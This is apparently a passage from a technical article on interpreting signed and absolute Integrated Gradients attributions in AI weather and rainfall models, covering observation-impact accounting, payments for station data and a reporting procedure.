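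Replacing every value separately is feasible for the 468 European grid points in the weather-station study, though it would take far too many model runs at full resolution. With 24 variables, this requires 11,232 local removals per date, or about 674,000 for all 60 dates and one model. Each run produces the whole forecast, so the same runs cover all five cities and all three targets. Using fewer dates, or removing patches instead of single points, would reduce the number of runs. The study's additional experiments include local ablation of individual variables, so some of the necessary results may already exist.

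Lucatelli and colleagues could run the whole-field half of the experiment on the forecasts they already tested without new model runs, if they kept the signed attributions and the change from removing each of the 166 fields. They would only have to sum each field's signed attributions, take the absolute value of each sum, and see whether the correlation rises or falls.

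## How should mixed-sign attributions be reported?

Readers can't recover signed sums from published absolute sums, or the other way round. An analyst can avoid this loss by reporting each variable's positive total $P_v$ and negative total $N_v$.

### Two totals instead of one

For the city forecast, the report would look like this, in °C relative to the forecast for average weather:

| Variable | Raised the forecast by | Lowered the forecast by | Net |
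|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 5.0 | 4.8 | +0.2 |
| Pressure | 2.3 | 0.7 | +1.6 |
| Humidity | 2.0 | 0.0 | +2.0 |
| All variables | 9.3 | 5.5 | +3.8 |

The last row preserves completeness, because

$$\sum_v P_v - \sum_v N_v = F(x) - F(x') .$$

The magnitudes of wind's two totals add up to its absolute sum of 9.8 °C, of which 9.6 °C cancelled. A reader who sees "+5.0 / −4.8" knows that wind had large local effects but hardly any net effect. In a chart, each variable can have one bar on each side of zero.

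Averaging the positive and negative totals over many forecasts loses the average size of the signed sum, so an analyst who wants to keep it has to report the average of $|S_v|$ as well. In the earlier example with two days and two locations, wind had positive and negative totals of 5.0 and 2.0 on the first day and 0.0 and 2.0 on the second. The averages are 2.5 and 2.0, which correctly give the average signed sum (0.5) and the average absolute sum (4.5). But wind as a whole moved the forecast by an average of 2.5 °C per day, up on one day and down on the other, and that figure can't be calculated from the two averages.

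Both totals still depend on resolution and noise. Merging locations 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, as before, reduces wind's entry to +0.5 / −0.3 without changing the net. Noise increases both totals in magnitude. The 10,000 distant humidity points with errors of 0.001 °C would add about 4 °C to each, changing humidity's entry from +2.0 / 0.0 to roughly +6.0 / −4.0. A reader couldn't distinguish this from real cancellation using the two totals alone.

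### Older methods that separate the signs

Some attribution methods already treat positive and negative contributions separately inside the network. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes this as one of two common strategies for improving attributions, along with averaging over several baselines. Its examples include the RevealCancel and alpha-beta rules.

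RevealCancel belongs to DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input. Suppose a neuron computes $f(z)$ from a summed input $z$, which is $z_0$ for the reference. Relative to the reference, the positive changes in its inputs add up to $p$ and the negative ones to $-n$. The rule gives the positive changes a combined credit of

$$\tfrac12\big[f(z_0+p)-f(z_0)\big]+\tfrac12\big[f(z_0+p-n)-f(z_0-n)\big] .$$

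The credit for the positive changes is the average of their effect on the neuron's output when they are added first and when they are added last. The credit for the negative changes is calculated the same way. These are the Shapley values of a two-player game, so the two credits always add up to the change in the neuron's output.

A rectified linear neuron outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. With $z_0 = 0$, $p = 4.8$ and $n = 5.0$, its output is zero before and after the inputs change. Along IG's straight path, the summed input falls from 0 to −0.2 and the output stays at zero, so IG gives every input zero, and $P_v$ and $N_v$ are both zero. RevealCancel gives +2.4 to the positive changes and −2.4 to the negative ones. It can therefore show opposing effects that don't appear in $P_v$ and $N_v$ when an analyst computes them from IG.

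The alpha-beta rule comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. If a neuron has score $R$, its positive inputs share $\alpha R$ and its negative inputs share $-\beta R$. Requiring $\alpha - \beta = 1$ keeps the total at $R$.

This rule separates the signs but can't measure how much cancels. Suppose a neuron's inputs contribute +5.0 and −4.8, and its score is 0.2. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the positive inputs get +0.4 and the negative ones get −0.2. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, a special case known as Deep Taylor, the positive inputs get +0.2 and the negative ones get 0. The cancellation fraction at this neuron is 2/3 in the first case and 0 in the second, because it depends only on the analyst's choice of $\alpha$ and not on the inputs.

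### Paying for weather data

Reporting two numbers doesn't work for every use. A payment to a station owner, for example, has to be a single amount and can't be negative. Ballandies and colleagues therefore pay by absolute attribution. They argue that if a station's data make the forecast worse, a quality filter should exclude the station before payment, rather than the owner receiving a negative reward.

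They also can't know at payment time whether a station helped, because the weather hasn't happened yet. When they later compared payments with ablation results, they found that 33–36% of the budget had gone to the wrong stations when payments were based on attribution scores, compared with 61–72% when all stations were paid equally.

They kept the signed scores for detecting exaggerated measurements, but someone without a station can commit fraud without exaggerating, by submitting the long-term average for a location. In their simulations, such a fake station kept 86% to 94% of an honest station's score.

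That is surprising, since IG gives zero to any value equal to its baseline, and their baseline was also a climatological mean. One possible explanation is that the score for a grid point adds up all variables there, including upper-air ones that a ground station doesn't measure. If so, the scheme should add up only the variables a station reports.

### Accounting for forecast errors

Weather centres have used signed sums for decades to measure how much each observation improved a forecast. A centre corrects an earlier forecast with new observations and runs the model again. Forecast sensitivity to observation impact (FSOI) divides the resulting change in forecast error among the observations. Lorenc and Marriott (2013), in *Forecast sensitivity to observations in the Met Office Global numerical weather prediction*, aimed to partition the total impact of a batch of observations in this way.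 The parts must keep their signs because they have to add up to that total.

Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025), in *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP*, applied FSOI to an AI model that forecasts directly from observations. GraphDOP was developed at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). If $E$ is the squared forecast error, $x'$ the model's earlier prediction of the new observations and $x$ the observations themselves, their formula amounts to

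$$E(x) - E(x') \approx \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\cdot \tfrac12\left(\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_i}(x') + \frac{\partial E}{\partial x_i}(x)\right).$$

This is IG with the forecast error as the output, except that it averages the gradient at only the two ends of the path. The sum is exact if the forecast model is linear.

In the city example, suppose the model is linear, the forecast was 12.0 °C before the new observations and 15.8 °C after them, and the temperature turned out to be 14.8 °C. The squared error fell from 7.84 to 1.00. Each value's impact on the squared error is its attribution multiplied by −1.8, the sum of the two forecast errors, −2.8 and +1.0.

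| | Wind | Pressure | Humidity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed impact (°C²) | −0.36 | −2.88 | −3.60 | −6.84 |
| Absolute impact (°C²) | 17.64 | 5.40 | 3.60 | 26.64 |

The signed impacts sum to the actual improvement of 6.84, while the absolute impacts sum to almost four times that, which is more than the entire error of the first forecast.

The four values that lowered the forecast, two for wind and two for pressure, increased the error. Those measurements may have been accurate. They count as harmful only because they moved the forecast away from the temperature later observed, while the other eight moved it closer.

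In real systems the split is much more even. Healy, Bormann and colleagues (2024) report in *Methods for assessing the impact of current and future components* that just over 50% of observations have a positive impact. *The THORPEX observation impact Inter-comparison experiment* found a share below 55% in every forecasting system it compared, and Majumdar gives 50–54% in slides for a World Meteorological Organization workshop. If all impacts were the same size, a 54% share would give a cancellation fraction of 0.92 and an absolute total 12.5 times the net improvement. Absolute sums would be useless for this purpose because they would count every harmful impact as a benefit.

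The sign of a single observation's impact is also weak evidence about its quality. Healy and colleagues call individual values noisy and recommend summing them in groups and testing for statistical significance. Grouped impacts in GraphDOP showed that most types of data reduced the error over the first two months of 2023, but two channels of a satellite microwave instrument increased it. A sum of absolute values could have ranked both channels as useful. Laloyaux and colleagues suggest that these channels mix signals from the surface and the atmosphere, which may make them harder for the model to interpret.

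Even a group's sign can reflect a fault in the model. GraphDOP is slightly too cold over northern Canada, so an observation colder than its prediction reinforces that bias and is more likely to count as harmful.

Signed accounts also leave open whether to report totals or averages. A total favours instruments that deliver many observations. Per observation, weather stations on Pacific islands had more than four times the impact of those in the United States or Europe. ECMWF used this figure to argue for continued investment in the island stations.

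*Preemptive Ensemble Forecast Sensitivity to Observations* (2026) still uses the method, estimating the impact of additional observations without rerunning the forecast model. Including the existing observations too lowered the total, because most of them reduced the error.

None of these totals predicts how removing the observations would change the forecasts. Healy and colleagues point out that if an instrument accounts for 20% of the total impact, removing it won't raise forecast errors by 20%, because the system would give more weight to the remaining data. FSOI can show a large benefit for a type of observation that makes forecasts worse because the system gives it too much weight. ECMWF therefore relies on experiments that add or remove observations when it decides whether to adopt a new source.

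### Contributions to accuracy over a whole dataset

A researcher may want to know which inputs make a model accurate in general. Signed attributions can average to zero over many examples, even for an input that the model relies on. Lelièvre and Chen (2024), in *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, solve this by multiplying each attribution by the difference between the true value and its average. With $A_{i,j}$ as the attribution of input $j$ in example $i$, the score is

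$$\frac{1}{\sigma_F\,\sigma_y}\;\mathbb{E}_i\big[A_{i,j}\,(y_i - \bar y)\big],$$

where $\sigma_F$ and $\sigma_y$ are the standard deviations of the predictions and the true values. The scores of all inputs add up to the correlation between the two.

Suppose wind contributes +3.0 °C on a day that is 4 °C warmer than average and −2.0 °C on a day that is 4 °C colder. Its average contribution is 0.5 °C. Multiplying each contribution by that day's departure from average gives 12 and 8, which are both positive because the contribution and the departure have the same sign on each day. If wind had contributed +2.0 °C on the cold day, the second product would have been −8.

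Lelièvre and Chen used this score on a network that estimates the contrast of a picture from a scan of the viewer's brain. The network's estimates had a correlation of 0.56 with the true contrast. The first visual area of the brain, V1, had a large positive score, while V2 and V3 had negative ones. Lelièvre and Chen think V2 and V3 correct overestimates from V1, in which case removing them would make the estimates worse, despite their negative scores. Retraining the network without them would test this explanation.

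### Two rainfall models

Readers can interpret a ranking only if they know how the analyst added up the attributions, and papers on weather models don't always make this clear. In *RainPro-8*, Pablos Sarabia, Nyborg and colleagues (2025) present a model that forecasts rain in Europe up to eight hours ahead from radar, satellite images and the output of a conventional weather model. They explain it with IG and write that they "aggregate feature attributions across space, time, and samples", which could mean a signed sum, an absolute sum or an average of either. Readers would have to check the public code to find out which.

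A reader can still infer some of this from the baseline, which is the minimum value of each input. No input value is below its baseline, so an attribution is negative only where the average gradient is negative. If a variable has attributions of both signs, the model must therefore be responding to it differently in different places or at different times. The model also predicts a rain probability close to zero at the baseline, so the signed scores for a single forecast should add up to roughly the predicted probability. Any negative score in a chart would prove that the signs were kept, but a chart with only positive scores wouldn't prove that they were dropped.

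Some of the conclusions probably don't depend on which sum was used. Recent radar images dominate the first few hours, which makes sense under either sum, since rain on the radar usually means more rain nearby soon afterwards. The low scores of the visible-light satellite channels are harder to interpret. Pablos Sarabia and colleagues say the scores are low because these channels work only in daylight. If they used signed sums, another possible explanation is that bright clouds raised the forecast in some places and lowered it in others, so the attributions cancelled.

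*DPSformer* raises the same problem. It reports an importance score per variable for each sample, averaged over the test data, but doesn't specify how the 4,096 grid points of each variable were combined into one score. The researchers could have taken absolute values at every grid point, on each sample's score, only on the final average, or not at all.

They conclude that the model relies less on sea-level pressure when it predicts heavy rain. With a signed sum, pressure's score could also have fallen because more of its positive and negative attributions cancelled. Storms often have sharp pressure contrasts, and a model that responds to a contrast gives attributions of opposite sign to its two sides.

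An absolute sum would rule out that explanation but leave another. The scores are relative, and the rainfall forecast, one of the model's inputs, became much more important for heavy rain. That could have lowered pressure's share even if the model relied on pressure as much as before.

One sentence in the methods section would prevent most of this uncertainty, for example: "For each forecast, we added the signed attributions over all grid points, took the absolute value, and averaged over 60 forecasts."

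### A procedure

An analyst with IG attributions for several variables can proceed as follows.

1. Check completeness on the signed attributions before taking any absolute values. In the city example they should add up to 3.8 °C. Absolute sums offer no such check, so an analyst who stores only those can't detect a faulty calculation later.
2. Calculate $P_v$ and $N_v$ for each variable, and from them $S_v$, $M_v$ and the cancellation fraction $c_v$. Publish the two totals together with their unit, the baseline and the output they explain.
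3. Rank the variables by $|S_v|$ and by $M_v$, and list the pairs that change order. Comparing only rank numbers isn't enough. Pressure is second in both rankings of the city example, yet its order relative to wind and to humidity reverses.
4. Merge neighbouring locations by adding their signed attributions, then calculate the totals and rankings again. This needs no further model runs. If the order by absolute sum changes, report the cell size with the ranking.
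5. Estimate the noise floor by doubling the number of integration steps, and treat two variables as tied if their scores differ by no more than the totals change. A method based on random sampling also needs repeated runs.
6. Run ablations for the variables in the reversed pairs, replacing each whole field once and then its values one location at a time. The city example needs 3 runs for the fields and 12 for the single values. If replacing the whole wind field changed the forecast by 2 °C instead of 0.2 °C, interactions would be too strong for the signed sum to stand in for the effect of removing wind, and the analyst should report the measured 2 °C next to the two totals.
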